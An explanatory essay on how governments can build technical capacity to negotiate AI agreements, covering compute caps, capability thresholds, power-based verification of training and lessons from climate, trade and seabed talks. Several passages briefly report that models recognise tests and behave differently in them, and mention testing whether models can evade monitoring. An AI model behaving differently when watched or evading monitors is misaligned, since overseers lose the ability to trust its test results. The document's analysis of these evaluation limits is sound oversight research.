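# Building state technical capacity to negotiate over advanced AI

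## What is technical capacity, and why would a negotiator need it?

Technical capacity is a government's ability to produce, check and use technical knowledge. It now matters to diplomats because governments have begun to negotiate over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, both with one another and with the companies that build them. Most governments employ few or no specialists who understand these models in detail. Such a government may still bargain well, but it may also sign whatever a few companies or powerful states propose, because nobody on its side can tell whether the terms would work as promised.

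### Advanced AI and its makers

"Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, producing images or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how companies make these models. Engineers first collect an enormous amount of text, images and other data. A training algorithm then runs the data through a network of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the "weights") whenever the output is wrong. This first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company then trains the model further for particular uses and releases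 it, either as an online service or by letting others download the weights.

Two features of this process matter to a negotiator. First, developers don't write a model's abilities into it by hand, so even they have to test it to find out what it can do. Second, few firms can afford it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known AI companies (firms that train advanced AI models) are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and LG in South Korea also train general-purpose models, but most countries have no such company.

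### What is on the table, and who sits across it

Governments could bargain over any stage of a model's development or use. They could limit training, for instance by capping training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26. They could require evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and ask for pre-release access so that their own testers can try a model before the public does. They could require companies to report incidents in which AI has caused harm. They could also bargain over who may use the best models and who may buy the chips used to train and run them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require companies to share certain information about risks, although most risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it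 in early 2026.

A negotiator's counterpart may be another state. By September 2026, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The advanced chips that AI needs had become an issue between states earlier, when the Biden administration drew up its "diffusion framework" for them. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy writer Anton Leicht treats that episode as the first flashpoint for middle powers (states other than the United States and China with significant economic or diplomatic weight) that had paid too little attention to advanced AI.

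The counterpart may also be a company. In late September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, alongside the president. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Smaller states have their own reasons to deal with companies directly. In its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House advised countries to offer AI companies some specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Leicht goes further and would rather sign with companies than with Washington, because he thinks quarrels over other issues derail US technology treaties too easily. In *Anton Leicht on how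 middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that a country build data centres for US companies and demand in return that any model on sale in America also be on sale in that country.

### The parts of capacity

For a negotiator, technical capacity has four parts: people, access, testing tools, and a route from findings to negotiating positions.

Technical capacity includes specialists who can read a technical claim and judge it. Even the United States finds them hard to hire. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) describes an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that federal agencies struggled to recruit staff able to evaluate AI contractors' proposals. Technical capacity also includes access to the models and relevant company records, preferably before release, and testing tools such as sets of test questions, simulated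 computer networks for a model to attack, and the computing power to run them.

Outsiders tend to forget that a finding has to reach the officials who write a delegation's instructions, in time and in words they can use. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) warns that hierarchy, accountability and confidentiality can all distort test results on the way to a decision. The paper studies AI tools that foreign ministries themselves use, but the warning also applies to findings meant for negotiators.

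Other writers divide the subject differently. Pozniak and Sania use six capacities, including security and monitoring of the wider AI industry. The literature reviewed in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) counts participation in international forums as a separate gap, alongside infrastructure, talent and the institutions that turn international norms into domestic enforcement. A government needs a seat at the talks, but it also needs people qualified to use it, and technical capacity addresses the second need.

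A team can be strong in one part of technical capacity and still be held back by the lack of another. In spring 2026 the US company Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), it gave access to 12 partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The US government also had access, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, which published its own evaluation in April. The institute is a government AI institute, meaning a public body that tests or studies advanced AI for its government. A cyber agency in a country without access might have had excellent engineers and a simulated network ready to run, but it could not have tested the model. Its diplomats would have had to rely on Anthropic's or Britain's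 account of the danger.

### How experts come to matter

Governments have had to negotiate over unfamiliar science before, notably over the ozone layer. The standard theory of how they cope comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. His subject was the "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise whose members have four things in common:

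1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, about what produces a problem and which policies would relieve it;
3. notions of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing evidence in their field;
4. a policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Expertise alone does not make a group an epistemic community. Haas wrote that economists as a whole are a profession, but a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community because its members also share a programme. Interest groups share programmes too, but they would carry on if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate. On these criteria, the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* are probably not an epistemic community as a group. They have common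 standards of evidence, but the report by design makes no specific policy recommendations, so it gives them no shared policy aim.

Such a network gets its influence from uncertainty. Haas meant uncertainty about how complicated physical or social processes behave and what would follow from interfering with them. Politicians need help with these questions, though they can guess at a rival's intentions without it, and the difficulty grows when success also depends on what other states choose to do. A crisis increases the need for help, because established procedures stop working and leaders may no longer know which course serves even their own political interest. So they turn to specialists, who interpret what causes the problem, how it bears on other issues, where the state's interests lie, and which policies might work. By declaring some options unworkable, the specialists narrow the choice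 before any minister makes it. If they then take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

AI fits the opening conditions well. When its scientific panel on AI issued a first report in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty", with evidence that changes fast and often conflicts. Whether the rest of the sequence follows is less clear. Haas himself held that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve, and that politics tends to decide the outcome when experts are divided. Agreement among experts also does not always produce agreement among states. With international commodity arrangements, new knowledge persuaded governments that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and their efforts to coordinate collapsed.

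Haas recommended measuring a community's influence by comparing countries where it was active with countries where it was not. But *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most researchers had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. This weakness in the evidence for the theory matters here because such studies can trace how experts' ideas get into a treaty but are much worse at showing how a country without experts would have fared.

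A government that borrows its expertise also takes a risk, because advisers bring their values along with their facts. Haas noted that experts whom leaders consult for political cover sometimes end up moving policy towards their own goals.

### Deference and power

In a negotiation, a government defers when it accepts another party's technical claims or draft terms because it cannot check them. This differs from yielding to power, as when a state understands that a clause is bad but signs anyway because it needs the chips, the investment or the alliance.

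In June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, not for any technical or business reason, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Foreign users lost access regardless of how much their governments knew about AI. The outage also shows a weakness in Leicht's advice to deal with companies and avoid Washington, since a company cannot promise access that its own government can cut off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI exposes middle powers to decisions made elsewhere.

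One way to distinguish deference from a lack of power is to ask whether the outcome would change if the weaker delegation had a technical team as good as its counterpart's. If it would, the delegation was deferring. If the delegation would knowingly sign the same text, the outcome was due to its counterpart's greater power, and hiring specialists would have done little beyond giving it a clearer view of what it was conceding.

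Knowledge and power are hard to separate in real cases. Haas insisted that control over knowledge is itself a form of power, and a company that decides who may test its model has both. Some leaders also appear to defer to technical advice when they are following it because it suits them. Haas set out two views of why leaders follow such advice. In the first, they look for credible information and defer to whoever can provide it. In the second, they defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. A minister who repeats a company's safety claims because he wants its data centre fits the second view, and better advisers would not change his mind.

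### Four tests of effective negotiation

Since weak states can negotiate well and still lose, the final bargain is a poor measure of skill. Four narrower tests do better.

The first part of technical capacity is being able to state the government's aims in technical terms. "Safe AI for our citizens" is too vague to draft from. A usable aim specifies which models a rule covers, who tests them, for what, how long before release, and what follows from a bad result. AI companies already write some of their own policies in this form, as "if-then commitments". In one example from Bengio and colleagues, roughly, if a model could meaningfully help novices to create and use biological or chemical weapons, then the company tightens security, restricts the model's deployment and monitors its use in real time. A government that cannot write such commitments itself will have to work from text that others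 have drafted.

Next, the government should be able to spot a false or loaded claim. Suppose a company reports that its "red team", a group hired to look for dangerous behaviour, found nothing serious. This may be true but mean little. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A specialist would ask about each of these, and would be wary if a company called a new model no more dangerous than the last because both score near the maximum on one test. When every model scores that high, the test no longer shows the differences between them.

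Changing the text is a harder test of technical capacity, and outsiders can sometimes check whether a delegation has passed it by comparing drafts. A competent reader of the White House commitment would notice at once that nobody outside the companies receives the audit reports. To change that, a delegation needs replacement wording ready and an expert close enough to the talks to defend it. Haas suggested looking for influential experts on delegation lists and among the people who draft background reports and brief diplomats. A specialist who has none of these roles may not influence the text, even if their analysis is correct.

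Finally, a government needs technical capacity to check whether the parties to a signed agreement are doing what they promised. This is called verification, and it requires access that continues after the talks end. Many safety assessments currently come from the companies themselves, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the scientific panel's findings. The Next Web (2026) reports that the panel also warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, Rosman (2026) wants South Africa to close this gap with its own independent evaluation and research capacity.

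Sometimes the company cannot verify its model's behaviour either. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A government that takes a company's word on such a model is relying on knowledge the company does not have. A clause guaranteeing the model's behaviour would be no more reliable, and a delegation with its own specialists should notice this while the text is still a draft.

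## Which technical questions would an AI agreement put to negotiators?

A limit on computing power looks safer to sign than a promise about a model's behaviour, because an inspector could in principle count operations. Suppose a counterpart proposes a one-line clause barring any party from training a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this figure to define the models they cover, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Before agreeing, a delegation would need to know what the clause allows, now and in a few years, and how anyone could tell that a party had broken it.

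### How much is 10^26 operations?

The arithmetic is short:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips run below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, together do 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to do 10^26 operations. A company with 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days, and could then start on another model. The clause limits the computing that goes into each model, but not how many models a company trains or how quickly.

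A newcomer could get even this calculation wrong by using the wrong utilisation figure. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on power networks, gives chip utilisation in training as often close to 80%, but that figure seems to describe how busy the chips are, and a busy chip can still run well below its rated speed. A delegate who put 80% into the formula would get 145 days instead of 289. Informed outsiders also find the right figure hard to estimate. In a forum thread that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commentator Vladimir Nesov had been assuming 60–70% for Anthropic's models and now guessed about 40%.

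The text would also have to define an operation, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. By Nesov's figures, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of older chips and makes Nvidia's newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. Negotiators would then have to decide which work counts. After pretraining, the first stage, comes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from this later stage, so a cap on pretraining alone would leave out much of what negotiators care about.

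### Why the number misleads

A more serious problem is that developers can train frontier models without exceeding the cap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also expects a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

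Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" of its models, and Nesov reads it as consistent with the largest having used more than 10^26 FLOPs. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements could be true if Sacks had other models in mind. A government would struggle to find out, because AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures either, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

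The cap also loosens with time, since engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then wrote capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. To find k they compared small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares one training recipe. That gave k = 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

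At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would, after one year, allow a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations to train when the parties signed. After two years, it would allow one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The company with 10,000 chips that needed 289 days to train a model at signing would need 48 days to train an equally capable one a year later, and about eight days the year after that.

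The factor of six is too uncertain to write into a treaty as a constant. Estimates for the three Llama families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and each family contained only four models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a slower pace, with training efficiency for one kind of image classifier doubling every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. The pace may have risen since then. A scheduled review with authority to lower the cap would handle this uncertainty better than a formula.

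A negotiator who knew none of this would think the clause stopped the most capable models and would make concessions to get it, perhaps by accepting inspections at home or dropping a demand for pre-release access. Yet a company as efficient as Anthropic could carry on with most of its plans. The clause would become weaker every year without any change to the text, and if amendments needed unanimous consent, the party with the best methods could block any tightening. The clause might even hurt the negotiator's own side, because a company with weaker methods needs more operations to build the same model. A middle power's national champion could therefore reach the limit while the leading American company stayed below it.

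Compute is still a useful measure because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. Nesov argues that a cap's value depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guesses that the strongest models of mid-2026 would still take about 10^26 operations to reproduce with newer methods. The thread's opening post raises the opposite worry, that agreements that rely on monitoring the largest clusters assume smaller ones cannot soon produce anything dangerous.

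The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that US regulation of large AI companies start at 10^25 operations, which 1,000 of the chips in the example would reach in 289 days. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller firms. His objection is stronger against a cap than against a reporting duty, because a company caught by a low cap loses its model instead of having to file a report.

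### Thresholds based on evaluations

An agreement could instead attach duties to what a model can do. The drafters would then have to define the ability and the test: which tasks, which tools, how much time, how many attempts, and whether the testers switch off the company's safeguards. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the test set-up, so a clause that named a test but left the set-up to the company would give the company some control over its own score.

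A single test also ages quickly, since most benchmarks stop distinguishing between leading models within months or years. An index that combines many tests lasts longer. The one that Ho and colleagues built treats each score as the result of a gap between a model's capability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, some model would cross a threshold set 14 points above today's best model in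 about a year. The parties could then leave the threshold where it is if it marks a danger, but they would have to keep raising it if its purpose is to pick out the most advanced models.

An index has political as well as technical weaknesses. It reduces ability to one number, which can hide uneven performance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images, so a model with an unremarkable total could still be unusually good at the one thing a government fears. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight, so negotiators would have to bargain over which tests to include.

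In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. It shows how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower figure is better. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan replied using OpenAI's own data, which Faisal (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

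The link between loss and ability may also be changing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not risen correspondingly faster (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*), and researchers disagree about why.

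Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Anthropic considers less safe. Anthropic's evidence for this is thin. In its automated audits of four recent models, the smallest scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest 2.67, but the largest also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. A delegation without specialists would have to choose between measures designed by two companies, using data the companies had collected about themselves. It also could not compare the companies' loss figures, because each company measures loss on its own text.

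Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include such "embedded evaluators", with access like an employee's. Negotiators would have to settle who appoints them and who reads their findings, because access alone may not be enough. METR, an independent evaluator, saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Foreign officials who read the published version see METR's conclusions without most of the support for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities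 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study, reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so an agreement would have to fund new tests as well as evaluators.

### Duties triggered by size or spending

A trigger based on a company's revenue or spending would shift much of this work from engineers to accountants. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, already includes a revenue trigger, placing its heaviest duties on companies that both train above 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the effect of such a law will depend partly on which companies it covers, and that choice will matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

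Treaty drafters would have to define whose money counts. A parent company's revenue may be far larger than its AI division's, and an investor may supply computing power instead of cash. Measurement would rely on audited accounts, which finance ministries know how to read, but these seldom separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute, and a treaty could require other developers to publish the same information.

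A spending threshold would be hard to keep current because it would go out of date as quickly as a compute cap. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, an equally capable model would then cost about $23 million, even if rents stay the same. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would raise it, when it would need to fall to keep covering equally capable models.

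A size threshold has a clear advantage over a cap on single training runs because it covers a company's whole research programme, including experiments and models for internal use. It also meets part of Sacks's objection. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks wrote that some of the duties in a draft bill could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But a small, efficient company would escape a size threshold, and a state-run programme has no revenue to measure. The second gap matters far more in an agreement between governments than in domestic law. A workable treaty might use size to decide who reports, planned compute to give early warning, and evaluations to decide which restrictions apply.

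### How would anyone check a compute limit?

The natural starting point is chip sales and export records, which show who bought chips and where they went. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives the most computing a party could do. But the world's stock is so large that even a small counting error matters. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that Epoch AI tracks the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. A 1% error in that count would be 150,000 chips, enough for fifteen clusters of the size in the example. The records also cannot show what the chips were used for.

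Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and compare them with the records. They could then check the count against the site's electricity use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of H100 servers that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, against the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. Such a server usually holds eight chips, so 10,000 chips would draw about 10.5 megawatts at peak, before cooling. An inspector who used the rated figure would expect nearly 13 megawatts and might wrongly suspect that chips were missing. Inspectors could also ask for activity logs from the chips, monitor the data passing between them, or interview staff. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that all three methods require trust in the operator's equipment or employees.

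Using the inspectors' own power meter avoids this problem. It works because training and inference (running a finished model for users) draw electricity in different patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the idea on one Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and took 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 AI models, in both training and inference, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier first identified whether the chip was doing AI work and then whether that work was training. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data, largely because the step in which training updates a model's weights leaves a distinctive trace.

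That is a good result for one chip under laboratory conditions. The models were small, with at most 21 billion weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that the method works on other hardware. A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also used measurements from an H200. The method would also need physical access and probably permanent on-site monitoring. When they simulated an uncooperative operator, detection was less reliable in some tests, though a refined detector recovered most of the loss.

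Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one slower meter could monitor a whole facility. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. The rhythm drifts, and the team tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples. A day contains 288 such samples, so a site that was not training would set off nearly three false alarms a day unless inspectors combined the readings. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off false alarms, much as earthquakes complicated the detection of nuclear tests. All of the data came from a simulation, so the 96% detection rate has not been confirmed at a working data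 centre.

Even a perfect detector of training would not show whether a site had broken the cap. Suppose inspectors find 20,000 chips of the kind in the example, and the meter shows 100 days of training. At full rated speed, the chips would have done about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is well over the limit. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 6.9 × 10^25, well below it. The agreement would have to fix an assumed utilisation in advance or require the company to give inspectors its training logs. A delegation that raised this only after signing would depend on the company's goodwill. Since power monitoring is not yet ready to support a treaty alone, a delegation could also reasonably ask for a joint trial at a large working site before accepting the method.

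Most governments already employ people who can read company accounts and trade records. The other skills are scarcer.

| Question | Skill needed | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an operation, and which stages of training count? | Experience of training large models | Mainly AI companies; outside researchers can estimate |
| How fast will a fixed cap loosen? | Statistics on training efficiency | AI companies, which hold the best data; Epoch AI and other research groups |
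| Which test result should trigger a duty? | Test design, with access to models before release | AI companies, METR and a few government AI institutes, such as Britain's |
| Which companies are large enough to cover? | Accounting and company law | Most finance ministries and tax authorities |
| Where are the chips? | Analysis of sales and export records | Chip makers, export-control authorities and Epoch AI |
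| Is a site training a model? | Electrical engineering and signal processing | Small research teams, including Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson and colleagues, with results from single chips and simulations |
| Did the training exceed the cap? | All of the measurement skills above, plus the ability to read training logs | AI companies, for their own models |

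## Do states with fewer experts get worse terms?

Most governments have nobody who could set a compute threshold or check one, but they won't necessarily sign worse agreements as a result. Research in other fields on whether a lack of expertise hurts states has had mixed results. In climate talks, countries with large delegations did no better than equally rich countries with small ones. In trade disputes, governments with more legal expertise challenged more of the barriers their exporters faced, and other countries imposed fewer barriers on them. Both findings are open to doubt, because the states with the most experts also tend to be rich and powerful.

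### Large delegations in climate talks

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured how close countries came to getting what they had asked for. Weiler asked delegates from 58 countries about their positions on eight issues, such as emission targets and money for adaptation, and compared the answers with the Cancún Agreements of December 2010. Some delegates skipped questions, which left 382 answers out of a possible 464. Each answer received a score:

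success = (1 − |position − outcome| / largest possible distance) × 100

A country that wanted 20 on some scale and got 50 would score 50 if the largest possible distance from the outcome was 60, because its own distance of 30 is half of that. A second version of the measure gave more weight to the issues a country had raised most often.

Other things being equal, the largest economy in the sample could expect over 30 points more than the smallest, while delegation size added almost nothing. Its effect was statistically significant only when Weiler left GDP out of the calculation, which suggests that large delegations appeared to do well because countries with large economies sent them.

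This is weak evidence against expertise, since a head count is a poor measure of what delegates know. Klöck and Castro (2022), who compiled the participant lists of climate conferences from 1995 to 2019, looked instead at who the delegates were, including whether small delegations made up for their size with experienced negotiators or people from outside government. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* (2020) found that delegation size depends on a country's interests as well as its resources.

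More seriously for this question, the success score rewards closeness to the outcome, whatever the reason for it, so a delegation that deferred completely by adopting the likely final text as its position would score 100. The United States had one of the lowest scores, partly because its positions were so far from the average, but few diplomats would conclude that it had little influence. As Weiler points out, the Cancún pledges were also collective, so a country could "lose" on a $100 billion promise and still decide how much to pay.

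### Small states, votes and drafts

Diana Panke, a political scientist, has studied how small states manage with few staff in the European Union, the United Nations and other forums. Small states can be very influential where each state has one vote or where a decision needs unanimity, and they do best when they concentrate on a few issues. Much of this research relies on diplomats' own accounts and on how actively a state takes part, neither of which directly measures the terms it gets. In negotiations over AI, a small state can withhold its consent at a UN conference, but it has no vote when it bargains alone with an AI company.

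Small states often lack that leverage in trade talks. *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, a study by Jones and Deere Birkbeck published by the Commonwealth, describes them as having little market access to offer, few negotiators and limited budgets. It found that a small state needs some negotiating power before its technical skill can influence the details of a text. Two ways to get that power are reframing the issue and joining a coalition. But the coalition members with the most technical capacity can easily dominate the rest.

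Expertise may count for more early in a negotiation. According to Lehigh University, its researcher Arias argues that scholars have overestimated the influence of powerful states by focusing on final votes, where economic and military pressure works best. That pressure is harder to apply while officials are drafting the text. Costa Rica, for example, championed a General Assembly resolution recognising a right to a clean environment, which passed despite opposition from China and other large states. However, the resolution was not binding, and large states may fight harder over a binding text.

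### Lawyers in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) provides better evidence, because there is a public record of which trade barriers its members challenge. Many of these are antidumping duties, extra tariffs on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap. For *Does Legal Capacity Matter?*, Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2008) surveyed WTO delegations to build an index of their legal capacity, then applied it to 1,321 antidumping investigations that 17 members opened between 1995 and 2005 against firms in 33 countries.

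Governments with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge antidumping duties at the WTO, and their exporters were less likely to face antidumping petitions. The second result is more interesting for a negotiator because it suggests that expertise can help a state even before anyone uses it. A foreign industry that expects a competent legal challenge may decide that a petition isn't worth filing.

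One advantage of the index over a head count is that it was only weakly correlated with income per head and the other stand-ins that earlier researchers had used for legal capacity (Busch and colleagues, 2009). It still doesn't fully separate knowledge from money. Busch reported in *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (2007) that 88% of responding delegations attributed the largest members' advantage to legal capacity, while 48% attributed it to market power. But the survey counted support from private companies and the ability to pay for litigation as parts of legal capacity, and a rich country has more of both. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that litigates often will train more lawyers.

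Two other studies differ on whether power matters. Guzman and Simmons examined which countries poor states choose to sue. Fear of retaliation should lead poor states to avoid powerful defendants, whereas a shortage of lawyers and money should lead them to save their few complaints for rich countries, where winning is worth more. They found evidence of the shortage but not of the fear. Bown (2005) studied which affected countries joined disputes between 1995 and 2000 and found that legal capacity, the ability to retaliate and the value of the exports at stake all mattered. The findings are compatible if power has little effect on whom a country sues but some effect on whether it goes to court at all.

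Poorer governments can get some of this expertise from outside. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an intergovernmental organisation that opened in Geneva in 2001, employs trade lawyers to work for developing countries. Donor governments and developing members fund it. The centre gives members and the least developed countries free legal advice, trains their officials and represents them in disputes at reduced rates. In 2002 it helped Peru win a case against the European Union over which fish could be sold as sardines. Two years later it helped Bangladesh challenge Indian duties on batteries, in the first WTO complaint by a least developed country. India dropped the duties within a year.

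These cases show that a small shared staff can act for governments when it would not make sense for each to employ its own. They don't show how many disputes the centre made possible, because Peru or Bangladesh might have found other lawyers. Lawyers also can't make up for the lack of a working court. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 it had too few members to hear cases. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing it.

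### The seabed-mining model

The clearest case of expertise changing a negotiation comes from the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Some 150 states had to decide who could mine the deep seabed for nodules, mineral lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They planned an International Seabed Authority that would license mining companies and collect payments on behalf of humanity. Developing countries wanted high payments, while industrial countries, where the companies were based, wanted low ones. Negotiators needed to know how much a company could pay and still find mining worthwhile. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially, and four industrial consortia held much of the relevant knowledge.

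In April 1978, as the United Nations (1978) recorded, the conference sent the financial terms to a negotiating group that any delegation could join. Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired it. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had by then built a computer model of a mining project. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, describes how it worked. A user entered facts about the site, such as its depth and its distance from port. The model then worked out the pumps, pipes and ships the project would need, priced them, and calculated how much money would come in and go out each year. From these cash flows it calculated the net present value:

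NPV = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here CFₜ is the cash flow in year t, and r is the discount rate, which makes later money count for less. The project's internal rate of return is the value of r at which the NPV is zero. If a company could earn a higher rate elsewhere at similar risk, it has no reason to mine.

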